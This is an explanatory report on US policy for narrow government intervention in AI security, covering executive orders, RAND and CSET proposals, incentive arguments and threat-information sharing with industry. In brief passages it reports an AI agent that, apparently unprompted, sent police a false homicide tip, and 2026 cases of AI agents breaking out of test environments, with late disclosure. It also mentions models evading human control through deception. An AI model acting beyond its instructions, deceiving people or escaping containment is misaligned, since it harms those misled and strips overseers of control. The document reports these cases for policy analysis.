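# Narrow government intervention and industry collaboration in AI security

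## What does narrow government intervention in AI security mean?

Narrow government intervention in AI security means that a government intervenes only where it has something companies lack, such as secret intelligence, or where companies' own incentives fall short. Everywhere else it works with industry through shared information and voluntary partnerships. The alternative is broad regulation, which sets general duties or licensing requirements for many developers, uses and kinds of harm. Most of the debate is about frontier developers, the few companies that build models at or near the highest current level of capability. The United States has taken the narrow approach furthest.

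### Security and safety

AI security means protecting AI systems from theft, sabotage and misuse, and protecting people from attacks that use those systems. AI safety means preventing serious harm from AI systems, including harm that nobody intended. Roughly, security work assumes an adversary, such as a thief, a saboteur or a criminal customer, while safety work also has to cover cases without one.

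The theft of model weights is a pure security problem because the harm comes from who holds the model, even if the model works exactly as its developer intended. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer monitoring its use.

The use of AI models for hacking is a matter of both AI security and AI safety. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, gives the example of attackers who use language models to write targeted phishing emails in bulk or to search code for flaws. The victim has a security problem, while the developer has to decide what its model should refuse to do, which most people in the field would call safety. Refusing all hacking-related requests is a poor answer, because defenders use the same skills to find and patch flaws before attackers can exploit them.

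The third case is a model that acts outside its instructions. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) mentions an AI agent (a model that carries out many steps without a human prompt for each) that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Assuming nobody told it to, that is a safety failure with no attacker. Such a failure also becomes a security matter if the agent accesses somebody else's computer without permission, because the owner has suffered a break-in whatever the cause.

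Official definitions also mix security with safety. The US National Security Agency's *Super Intelligence Security Center* defines AI security as protecting AI systems "from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". (The agency writes "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's word for AI since September 2026.) "Revealing" covers theft and "learning" covers tampering with training data, but "doing the wrong thing" could be either security or safety. President Biden's October 2023 order also mixed the two. Its definition of a high-risk model, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful hacking, and the evasion of human control through deception.

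Because security and safety overlap, one test can serve both. A red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission, may find a way for criminals to misuse a model and also find behaviour that its developer never wanted. So a government that confines itself to security also gets some safety, though how much depends on what the testers look for.

### Four ways to be narrow

An intervention can be narrow in whom it covers, which harms it addresses, which tools it uses, or how long it lasts. A policy that its supporters call narrow may be narrow in only one of these ways.

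The 2023 order required companies to report to the government on their most powerful models, and it used computing power to define which models were covered. Until the Commerce Department set other conditions, the requirement applied to any model trained using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them, with the threshold set at a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would take 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to reach the general threshold for models. Real training runs would take longer because they fall short of the theoretical maximum.

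The order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 defines the models it covers by their capabilities rather than by computing power, which is easy to count but only a proxy for what a model can do. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a "covered frontier model" is one whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold set through a classified process, and the director of the NSA decides which models qualify. This test is closer to the actual worry, but outsiders cannot see where the threshold is.

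The Institute for Law & AI sorts the harms that lawmakers try to address into six groups: false information, biased automated decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm from automation, security threats and psychological harm. A policy on AI security addresses only security threats, and often only some of them. The voluntary testing in the June 2026 order covers only cyber capabilities, whereas the 2023 order touched on nearly all six groups.

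The choice of tool matters as much. A government can share intelligence, test models, demand reports, order audits, require a licence before release, or prosecute offenders afterwards. Trump's order of June 2026 relies on voluntary testing and existing criminal law. It also bars officials from treating its section on frontier models as authority to require a licence.

Time limits get less attention, though companies care a good deal about them. Under the June 2026 order, a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners (organisations that get the model early, chiefly to strengthen their defences) receive it. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The 2023 reporting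 duty had no such limit and required companies to supply information "on an ongoing basis".

### Narrow is not the same as voluntary

Whether an intervention is narrow is separate from whether it is voluntary, though people often confuse the two, perhaps because recent American policy has been both. A law that required the five largest developers to have outside auditors check their security every year, and fined those that refused, would be narrow but binding. A general pledge by the whole industry to develop AI responsibly would be broad and voluntary.

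| | Voluntary | Binding |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Government testing of models with strong cyber capabilities before release (June 2026 order) | Reports to government on the largest training runs (2023 order) |
| Broad | The companies' commitments of July 2023 on security, bias, privacy and more | A licence that every AI developer must hold for every use |

Whether a policy is narrow is a separate question from whether it is voluntary, and critics may object to one but not the other. Someone who objects that companies can walk away from a voluntary agreement could accept a narrow law. But making a policy compulsory would not satisfy critics who think it is too narrow because it ignores discrimination or lost jobs. Some existing laws are both narrow and binding. For example, the California and New York statutes on catastrophic risk impose duties only on large frontier developers.

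### RAND's spectrum

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the US research organisation RAND, examines how much compulsion government should use. It draws on security rules in other industries and on 17 interviews with people from government, AI companies and the cybersecurity field. It offers four approaches as ideas to adapt, not as a complete list.

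Government-enforced standards are at one end of the range. Congress would pass a law, and a new institute in the Commerce Department would apply it to developers of high-risk general-purpose models. A developer would register its model, assess its own security and submit a security plan. The institute would place it in a risk tier, review the plan, inspect the site and continue auditing it, and government testers would try to break in. A company that fell short would first get a remediation plan. It could then face graduated penalties, public disclosure or an order to suspend operations.

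The next approach, authorisation for federal use, needs no new statute because it works through the government's purchasing power. Developers that wanted to sell to federal agencies would have to meet security standards, which would be stricter for more sensitive uses, and an outside assessor would check their compliance. The programme would extend FedRAMP, the existing federal scheme for approving cloud services. Developers that failed to comply would have their authorisation suspended or revoked. The requirements would not apply to companies that do not seek federal customers.

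Under industry-led certification, a consortium would write the requirements and run the scheme. Members would undergo an outside audit, a committee would review the result, and a public register would list the companies that passed. Mitch and colleagues call this "voluntary but binding". As with professional bodies, companies could choose whether to join, but members would have to follow the rules or publicly lose their certificate.

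The last approach is self-regulation with public-private collaboration. Each company chooses its own security practices, and there is no common standard to enforce. Government helps by writing technical standards, sharing threat intelligence, lending its own penetration testers, and giving companies access to staff-vetting programmes.

The four options are ordered from most to least compulsory, not from broad to narrow. Even the strictest would cover only the security of high-risk developers, so a person could favour any of them and still support narrow intervention. Current US policy on frontier models is closest to the least compulsory option.

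### The agencies

Four government bodies come up repeatedly in this field.

- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US Commerce Department body that tests models for national security risks by agreement with companies.
- CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is the part of the Department of Homeland Security that directs the cyber defence of civilian federal agencies and helps operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and utilities, to defend themselves.
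- The NSA, an intelligence agency within the US military establishment, gathers foreign intelligence, protects the government's most sensitive systems, and works with industry to find and counter weaknesses in AI.
- The UK AI Security Institute is the British government body that tests advanced models for serious risks and researches ways to reduce them.

CAISI is now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though most documents about its work still use the older name. Its page on the website of its parent institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It leads the unclassified evaluations and concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It has little power to compel anyone. Steptoe's *National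 Security and the AI Action Plan* points out that it cannot issue regulations, and the Associated Press puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

### From the 2023 pledges to the June 2026 order

American policy began as voluntary and broad. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced promises from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) include testing by outside experts before release, protection of unreleased model weights, and a way for outsiders to report flaws. They also include watermarks for AI-generated content, research on bias and privacy, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change. The administration presented the commitments as a first step. It was preparing an executive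 order and planned to pursue legislation.

Biden's order of 30 October 2023 was very broad. It had eight guiding principles, including support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy, and it gave tasks to agencies across the government. It also contained the narrow, binding duty on companies doing the largest training runs. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to have the Commerce Department require these companies to report what they were training and how they protected the process, who held the model weights and how they guarded them, and how the model had done in red-team tests.

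Trump revoked the order, including its narrow duty, on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The administration's *AI Action Plan* website lists the revocation under the heading "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". When the Commerce Department launched CAISI later that year, it complained of regulation "under the guise of national security" in a statement that ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* reproduces.

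The U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) took the same position, with a section on removing "red tape and onerous regulation", but it kept a role for government in security. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan called on CAISI to evaluate the national security risks of frontier models together with their developers, and encouraged CISA to update its incident response guides. The plan also proposed an AI information sharing and analysis center, through which operators of critical infrastructure would exchange warnings. IAPS's *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* welcomed the center, and IAPS had itself recommended some of these measures. The plan also suggested that regulators explore using evaluations when they apply existing law, which Steptoe took as a sign that voluntary tests might eventually lead to rules.

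The June 2026 order set up voluntary testing of covered frontier models and a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws with AI. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* treats it as a companion to a December 2025 order, issued about six months earlier, that aimed at overriding state AI laws.

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage, and the leaders of six technology companies joined him in a voluntary accord on internal controls and audits. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, says that the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now, and that voluntary commitments can, over time, shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. A few days later, Trump put the Director of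 National Intelligence in charge of a new group that also includes the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that politics would influence its findings. Others thought that being closer to the president might finally bring it funding.

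## Why would government act only at certain points?

Supporters of narrow intervention give four main reasons. Government and companies hold different knowledge. Companies spend too little on security because other people bear part of the loss. Early rules may be wrong and hard to undo. Heavy duties may favour large firms over small ones and foreign developers over domestic ones. Someone can accept one of these reasons and reject the rest, and some of the reasons support binding rules as strongly as voluntary ones.

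### Government and companies know different things

In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, a Hoover Institution essay, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) write that governments have classified threat intelligence and long experience of vetting people, keeping intruders out of facilities and, at their best, running counterintelligence investigations. They say companies have the capital, the engineers and the models. Zelikow and colleagues don't expect public institutions to catch up in the foreseeable future, so they want a partnership in which companies do most of the technical work.

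Companies also have the usage records. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch what customers ask it to do, and may notice a hacking group before any agency does. The government may know which foreign state the group works for.

Some tests need both government and companies. To find out whether a model would help somebody build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which answers are correct, and much of that knowledge is secret. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of American warheads, which evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. Zelikow and colleagues also want governments to study what hostile states could do with models trained on their own military or criminal data, work that no company would do for profit.

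The same goes for protecting model weights. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) point out that no AI company has decades of experience running anything as complex as the US system of classification and security clearances. Zelikow and colleagues quote RAND researchers who doubt that a company could reach the highest level of protection without substantial government help.

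This is a good case for cooperation but a weaker one for keeping it voluntary. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, starts from much the same premise but wants Congress to make government reviews compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, he argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the clearances to replace those reviews. Zelikow and colleagues themselves note that the Defense Production Act already lets the president make firms take part, though they would prefer that he not rely on coercion.

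Secrecy also limits what government can offer. As CSET acknowledges, agencies will hold back intelligence that could expose a source. They can still share what they have learned from running secure facilities.

Companies also know whether anybody can comply with a proposed rule. Drawing on her time helping to write American export controls on AI chips, McNaughton (2025) thinks, in *AI National Security Policy*, that whether a policy is practical matters more than whether it is otherwise good or bad. That overstates it, since an easy rule can still be useless, but officials who never ask the people who must follow a rule will probably write a bad one. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has published a case for going beyond consultation and letting industry lead.

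### Companies bear only part of the loss

If a thief copies a model's weights and uses them to attack hospitals, the developer loses a trade secret, but patients may suffer much greater harm. Mitch and colleagues found the same gap between an owner's losses and the public's in other industries. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of the kind of chemical facility that federal security rules used to cover. An owner who weighs the cost of better security against only the company's own possible losses doesn't count the harm to most of those people.

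Mitch and colleagues accept, up to a point, the counterargument that AI companies already have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property and reputations, and plenty of money and skill to do it. But they doubt this is enough against state hackers, especially when developers are racing each other and see security as slowing them down.

Government help would be enough in a case like this invented one. If a security measure costs a firm $4 million, saves the firm $3 million in expected losses and saves other people $5 million, the firm would lose $1 million by investing, so it declines. Society as a whole would have gained $4 million (3 + 5 − 4).

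Suppose government offers threat briefings and penetration testers, and the firm's cost falls to 2. The firm now gains 3 − 2 = 1, so it invests without being ordered to. Whether the public gets good value depends on what the help costs. If government spends 2 to save the firm 2, it has only paid half the bill, and society still gains 8 − 2 − 2 = 4. If the help costs only 0.5, because government already has the intelligence and the testers, society gains 8 − 2 − 0.5 = 5.5. So help makes most sense where government can supply something more cheaply than the firm could get it elsewhere.

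The same help isn't enough when the firm has too little at stake. If the total benefit is still 8 but the firm saves only 1 and other people save 7, society would still gain 4 at the original cost of 4. But the firm would lose 1 by investing even with its cost cut to 2, so it would refuse. Government would have to push the cost below 1, require the measure, or make the firm liable for part of what others lose. If the firm were liable for 2 of the 7, investing would save it 3, which is more than the reduced cost of 2, so it would invest. Winter and Bullock want legislatures to reform liability law along these lines because they doubt that companies would otherwise take enough care.

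The disasters that worry people most look more like this second case. A developer can lose no more than it owns, but an engineered pandemic or a long power grid failure could cost far more than any company is worth. The incentive argument therefore supports voluntary help against ordinary theft and points towards liability or a binding duty for the very worst harms, though both policies could be narrow.

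Nobody has good real-world figures for this example. Mitch and colleagues made informed judgments, rating voluntary collaboration low on the security it achieves and on likely compliance, but high on sparing industry any burden. The RAND team had too little public data on how well firms protect themselves under regulation to say which kind of scheme produces the best security.

### A rival changes the calculation

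Mitch and colleagues also warn that a developer may hold back on security if it believes its peers are doing so. We can see why by adding an identical rival to the first case, where a firm with government help gains 1 by investing. If only one firm invests, security work delays its product while the rival carries on. If the firm loses a further 2 from this delay, it ends up with 1 − 2 = −1. The outcome then depends on whether the rival profits from the delay.

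| | Rival gains nothing from the delay | Rival gains 2 from the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Both invest | 1 each | 1 each |
| Only one invests | −1 for the investor, 0 for the other | −1 for the investor, 2 for the other |
| Neither invests | 0 each | 0 each |

If the rival gains nothing, each firm does best by copying the other, which game theorists call an assurance game. A firm that thinks its rival is more likely than not to invest should invest as well. Mutual assurance is enough to get both to invest, and a joint announcement or a shared standard could provide it. Once each firm expects the other to invest, neither gains by backing out.

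If the rival gains 2, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that breaks its promise gets 2 instead of 1 if the other keeps its promise, and 0 instead of −1 if the other breaks it. Each firm does better by breaking its promise whatever the other does, so both end up with 0 when they could have had 1. Each firm therefore needs to be able to check the other's work in time to stop its own. If cheating were discovered only after the rival's product was on sale, the scheme would also need a penalty of more than 1.

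Some industries have built such schemes. Payment card fraud at one merchant damaged trust in the whole system, so an industry consortium wrote common security rules and had members checked, without waiting for government. But Mitch and colleagues cite tests in which some scanning tools missed known flaws, so firms with serious weaknesses were still certified. In the electricity industry, some companies did not fully follow the voluntary standards, so the industry's standards body asked for the power to punish them. Congress granted it in 2005.

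Winter and Bullock use a similar point against people who think private governance is all AI needs. They concede that a consortium of developers might well write better standards than a government could. But the consortium could not force a defector to follow them, and they think it would be reckless to assume that nobody will defect when billions of dollars are at stake.

Some evidence suggests that frontier developers are in a prisoner's dilemma rather than an assurance game. Former employees have described a lax attitude to security that came from a wish not to slow down, and CSET notes that companies may feel pressure to release models that cross their own risk thresholds because a competitor may release something similar anyway. This evidence is not conclusive, and the answer may differ between security measures, since restricting researchers' access to the weights might slow development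 but better locks on a server room would not.

### CSET's three measures

CSET's *Beyond corporate promises* is probably the clearest attempt to turn these arguments into recommendations. It starts from the frameworks that companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published on how they will handle severe risks. CSET argues that because comprehensive legislation may be years away, government should meanwhile support those frameworks in three ways.

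The first is to share national security expertise. CSET wants the NSA and CAISI to explore how companies could protect some model weights against foreign states. Such protection could take years because so many untrusted people use the models every day. CSET also calls for government and companies to share threat intelligence with each other, and for more testing with classified data on chemical and biological risks. The Department of Homeland Security would prepare for emergencies that start with an AI system and spread from one sector to another.

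The second is to promote transparency. Every frontier developer would publish the specification it uses in training to define how its models should behave, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do. It would also disclose who has access to its most dangerous capabilities and publish enough evidence for outsiders to judge whether it follows its own risk framework. Developers could report more sensitive matters, such as a sudden jump in hacking ability, to a government body instead. CSET also proposes a secure reporting line for whistleblowers, protection from retaliation, and legal protection for outside researchers who test models.

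The third is to develop best practices. CAISI would bring companies and experts together to agree on how to identify, test for, and reduce risks, which risks are intolerable, and who inside a company should be responsible. Smaller developers could adopt the results without paying for all the research themselves. Courts could use them to decide whether a company took reasonable care. If a proposed practice proved unworkable, regulators would find out before writing it into law.

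In the worked example, shared expertise lowers a firm's costs, while transparency and common practices help each firm see what its rivals are doing, but none of these measures penalises a firm that defects. CSET partly allows for this by saying that legislation "may be required" if companies do not voluntarily disclose the essential information. It also thinks federal law could require disclosure and protect whistleblowers. The proposal is therefore narrow throughout, but voluntary only at first.

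### Early rules may be wrong and hard to undo

Winter and Bullock use the term "radical optionality" for avoiding over-regulation for now while building government's ability to regulate well later. They base this approach on four assumptions.

1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
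2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks they will bring or how best to manage them.
3. A technology with such large military uses will need some government oversight in the end.
4. Government needs years to build the capacity for that oversight, so it can't wait until the systems exist.

The second assumption is the reason to delay detailed rules, and the fourth is the reason to act in the meantime. Winter and Bullock argue that governments have a terrible record of predicting technology. Their example is a 1992 law on home audio taping, which the personal computer made largely obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. Another example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, vetoed by the governor, that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently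 spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. An agency could have changed the threshold fairly quickly, but changing it in statute would have required a new bill.

In the meantime, Winter and Bullock want developers to report to government and publish their safety policies, with audits to follow. They also want protection for whistleblowers, better-paid experts in government, more testing of models and voluntary security standards for the whole supply chain. Several of these measures are binding duties, but Winter and Bullock argue that the burden is small. They estimate that the reporting rule the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. CNAS (2025), a national security think tank in Washington, similarly wants the federal government to get better at spotting AI risks,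 adapting policy and responding to incidents "without overregulating".

The "radical" part of the proposal is its budget. Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost without limit on preparation. They argue that even a 5% chance of improving the most important invention in history would repay the money many times over. That follows only if the first assumption holds and the spending could make a large difference. They don't defend the first assumption, which they treat as a question others have debated at length. A reader who thinks transformative AI is very unlikely could still support a modest version of the programme, but not near-unlimited spending.

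The worry that rules are hard to reverse applies mainly to acts of Congress, since Congress passes few laws (only 27 bills became law in 2023). For the same reason, Winter and Bullock oppose a broad federal ban on state AI laws, which Congress would be unlikely to undo or to follow with rules of its own. Executive orders are much easier to reverse. The reporting duty in Biden's 2023 order lasted less than fifteen months before Trump revoked it. But the government's capacity to regulate can disappear just as easily, and when an agency loses its funding or staff, the government loses that option.

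Libertarians have the opposite fear, that government will use whatever capacity it builds. As Bullock (2026) describes their objection, agencies given new powers may imagine problems that justify using them. He admits he can't promise that nobody will abuse these powers, but he replies that public demand for regulation may surge at some point, and companies would then be better off with a competent regulator. Winter and Bullock add that Congress and the White House should supervise the agencies, and they deliberately leave expanded emergency powers out of their proposals. These answers are fairly convincing for hiring and testing, but less so for reporting duties, which Winter and Bullock agree could grow into a real burden if badly designed.

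### Heavy duties can favour the wrong firms

Compliance has fixed costs. A rule that costs every developer $1 million a year takes 10% of the revenue of a firm that brings in $10 million, but 0.01% for a firm that brings in $10 billion. Mitch and colleagues therefore warn that strict security standards could keep small companies out of the market. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, makes the same complaint about state laws that differ from one another. He said at a panel that some services might withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

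A size threshold removes much of the burden on small firms. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains. No small start-up trains at that scale. The burden on small firms is therefore a reason to make rules narrow, but it has little bearing on whether those rules should be binding.

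The argument about foreign competition is harder to answer. If security duties slow American developers and Chinese ones face nothing similar, the Chinese ones may catch up. Zelikow and colleagues give another reason for concern, which is that governments will depend on private firms for their own defences and so need those firms to thrive. But security is a special case, because a developer that moves fast and has its weights stolen gives its rivals the results of its work. CSET warns that American models are vulnerable to this kind of theft by the Chinese Communist Party. A security rule that delayed a developer by a month but prevented one such theft could well leave it further ahead.

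Having no clear rule also has drawbacks. McNaughton argues that slow and uncertain policy itself helps China, since companies can't plan around rules that may change or that they haven't seen. She was talking about chip exports, where controls of some kind were coming anyway. The comparison to frontier models is less direct, though a developer deciding how much to spend on security would presumably also like to know what government will ask for next year.

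Estimates of the overall cost deserve caution. The chief economist of CCIA, a trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that, or 94%, is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

### Who draws the line?

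Critics suspect that "narrow" intervention means whatever intervention the companies will accept. When the Biden administration announced the voluntary commitments of July 2023, Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, told Tech Brew (2023) that the companies wanted to help "develop the test by which they will be graded". Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, thought the vague wording might reflect how far the companies had been willing to go, and said that government should not compromise with them at all. The pattern continued in 2025, when Google and OpenAI, in comments on the AI Action Plan that Just Security collected, asked for federal law to override state AI rules that they saw as fragmented.

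McNaughton argues that everyone involved has a bias, including companies, so the policymaker should act like a judge, hearing all sides and then deciding. This is reasonable up to a point, but a judge who gets all the technical evidence from one party is in a weak position. Zelikow and colleagues recognize this problem. They say that companies should not assess their own work, but concede that most of the money and expertise for evaluating models is still inside those companies. They conclude that government must at least be able to judge the quality of the companies' tests, even if it cannot repeat them.

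Government can also set the threshold itself, as it does in the June 2026 order, where the threshold is classified. Companies then have less control over the definition, but the public has hardly any.

### What waiting could cost

The other main objection is that government may be too late by the time it is sure it needs to act. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, made this point at the panel Keith covered. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said of a proposed federal law that would block some state rules for that long.

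Winter and Bullock agree with some of this. They write that if governments start building capacity only once the dangers are obvious, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. They also say institutions handle exponential trends badly, and give the example of experts who played down COVID-19 in early 2020. One remedy they propose is the if-then rule, a law passed in advance that takes effect only when a specified event happens, such as a model passing a certain test of hacking ability. This avoids the delay of passing a law during a crisis. But someone still has to choose the trigger and notice when a model reaches it, and institutions' poor record on exponential trends suggests they may do this badly.

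Waiting to act is more harmful when the damage can't be undone. If a company's reporting turns out to be inadequate, government can ask for more next year, but it can't recover stolen weights or recall a model that its developer has published for anyone to download. This is why Zelikow and colleagues, who otherwise want voluntary guidance first, would presume against releasing the weights of frontier models until someone independent has evaluated them. By their reasoning, the case for acting early is strongest for a few irreversible steps and much weaker for everything else.

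Winter and Bullock's fallback argument, made in April 2026 to readers who want stricter rules now, is that their measures can pass, whereas a treaty banning frontier development or a moratorium on building data centres has no realistic chance in the near future. In November voters gave the Democrats control of both houses of Congress and, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. The law firm also reports support in both parties for compulsory risk frameworks for frontier developers. A treaty still looks unlikely, and a Republican president can veto whatever Congress passes. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write that it is too early to tell what form the new majority's AI policy will take. But a narrow binding law is more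 likely to pass than it was in the spring, so the claim that nothing stronger can pass is now a weaker reason to stay with voluntary measures.

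## How do AI companies and government share threat information?

American AI companies and federal agencies share threat information voluntarily, through several overlapping channels that were mostly developed for defense contractors and critical infrastructure. Developers also share information with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In July 2025 the Trump administration called for a dedicated AI information-sharing center, but it had apparently not opened one by early December 2026. No single agency is clearly in charge.

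### Three levels of information

Threat information can be anything from a judgment about another country's intentions to a suspicious internet address. Mitch and colleagues at RAND sort it into three levels that cybersecurity firms already use. Strategic information is high-level analysis that helps executives decide how much to spend on security and what to spend it on. Operational information describes a particular campaign and the people behind it, so managers can plan against their methods. Tactical information is short-lived detail that a security team can act on the same day.

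| Level | AI example | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | An assessment that a foreign intelligence service has begun to target frontier models | Mainly government, through secret intelligence |
| Operational | The methods one hacking group uses to break into AI companies | Both, since agencies follow groups across many victims and companies investigate attacks on themselves |
| Tactical | The internet addresses and malware used in an attack, or the accounts using a chatbot to write phishing emails | Mainly companies, through their own networks and usage records |

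Government also provides some tactical information, such as CISA's catalogue of software flaws that attackers are already using, which helps security teams decide what to patch first. Companies hold some strategic information too. A developer's plans for a data centre abroad affect how exposed its data will be, and an agency can't judge that risk without knowing the plans.

The government sometimes shares strategic judgments openly. On 3 December 2026, members of the White House's AI task force met companies that had signed the September accord. The officials repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. This assessment helps executives judge how serious the threat is, but it includes no specific signs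 of an attack for security teams to look for.

One industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that agencies share too much tactical data, which firms can often get themselves, and too little analysis that would help executives. Secrecy may partly explain this, since an internet address usually reveals less about an agency's sources than an account of a foreign service's plans does.

### Clearances, secure rooms and tearlines

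An agency that wants to share classified intelligence with an AI company can either give someone there a security clearance or write a version that needs no clearance.

A clearance is government permission to see classified material, granted after a background check. The most sensitive intelligence must also stay in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a secure room built to prevent eavesdropping. Google and Microsoft take part in classified sharing, but Mitch and colleagues note that newer AI companies may lack the facilities. Anthropic has asked the government to speed up clearances for people in the industry.

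Clearances let agencies tell company staff more, but cleared staff can't pass the details to uncleared colleagues. Suppose an agency tells a company's head of security that a foreign service has recruited somebody at one of the company's suppliers. If the engineer who manages the supplier's access has no clearance, the head of security can tell her to cut it off but can't tell her why. That is enough for a simple instruction, but much less useful if the engineer has to know what to look for.

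A tearline avoids this problem by leaving out the source. It is a declassified extract that gives the main signs of a threat, and anybody on the security team can use it. But without the source, the company has less to go on when it decides whether to believe the warning. This hardly matters if the tearline lists some addresses to look for, because looking takes little effort. A company would want much more evidence before replacing a supplier.

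Intelligence agencies can share only what they have collected. Mitch and colleagues therefore suggest that the US government review its National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which guides what those agencies collect, to make sure it gives threats to AI companies the right priority.

### An attempted theft, step by step

The following invented case combines the reporting checklist in CISA's January 2025 playbook on AI with a cycle that Mitch and colleagues sketch for a phishing campaign against AI companies. Their example doesn't involve model weights, but tricking an employee into giving up a password is an obvious first step towards stealing the weights.

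1. An engineer's account logs in at night from an unfamiliar address and starts copying files from the servers that hold a model's weights. The company's security team blocks the account and finds that the engineer had typed her password into a fake login page. The team now has the address, the fake page and the email that led to it, but doesn't know who sent the email or whether other companies received it.
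2. The company emails a report to CISA. Following the checklist, it describes the incident, how it detected it, and which AI systems and users the incident affected.
3. CISA analyses the report, removes the company's name and shares an unclassified version with other companies.
4. Analysts at an intelligence agency recognise the fake page as the work of a foreign group they have been following. They write a tearline that lists other addresses the group uses and describes its usual next move, which is to come back through a contractor's account. They leave out how they know.
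5. The intelligence agency sends the tearline to a lead agency, which passes it to the security teams at all the AI companies.
6. Each company searches its own records and reports what it found, even if it found nothing. The empty searches help analysts see which companies the group is after.
7. The lead agency combines the results, takes out the names and sends them to the intelligence agency. Companies that found traces of the group get further details.

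The company that reported the attack learns to check its contractors' accounts, and the other companies get a warning they might not otherwise have received. Mitch and colleagues start their own cycle at the fourth step, with intelligence the government already has.

This cycle could fail in several ways. The playbook covers incidents and vulnerabilities, and Mitch and colleagues suggest explicitly adding indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the address and the fake page in the first step. Other companies need exactly this information. The cycle also assumes a lead agency, which the United States hasn't named.

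Sharing threat information depends above all on the company reporting it. OpenAI and other developers disclosed a series of cases in 2026 in which AI agents broke out of their test environments. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* says the disclosures often came weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers found the problem. These were failures of the companies' own systems, and a company may well tell an agency before it tells the public. Still, the delays don't suggest that companies are in the habit of reporting promptly.

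### The channels that exist

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's partnership with companies, other agencies and foreign partners, produced the playbook. About 150 AI specialists from government and industry contributed, and the work included two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through their response to an attack. The 33-page playbook also lists what CISA may do with the information it receives, according to Smith (2025) in *CISA Guidebook Enables Cybersecurity Collaboration in AI Community*. Companies can use it as part of their ordinary incident response plans.

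JCDC is one of several federal channels. The NSA's AI security center shares threat intelligence with defence contractors. The FBI runs InfraGard, which sends warnings to critical infrastructure companies, and the Pentagon has its own exchange with its suppliers. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War jointly manage Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. An AI company with defence contracts that discovers an intruder could reasonably contact any of several offices.

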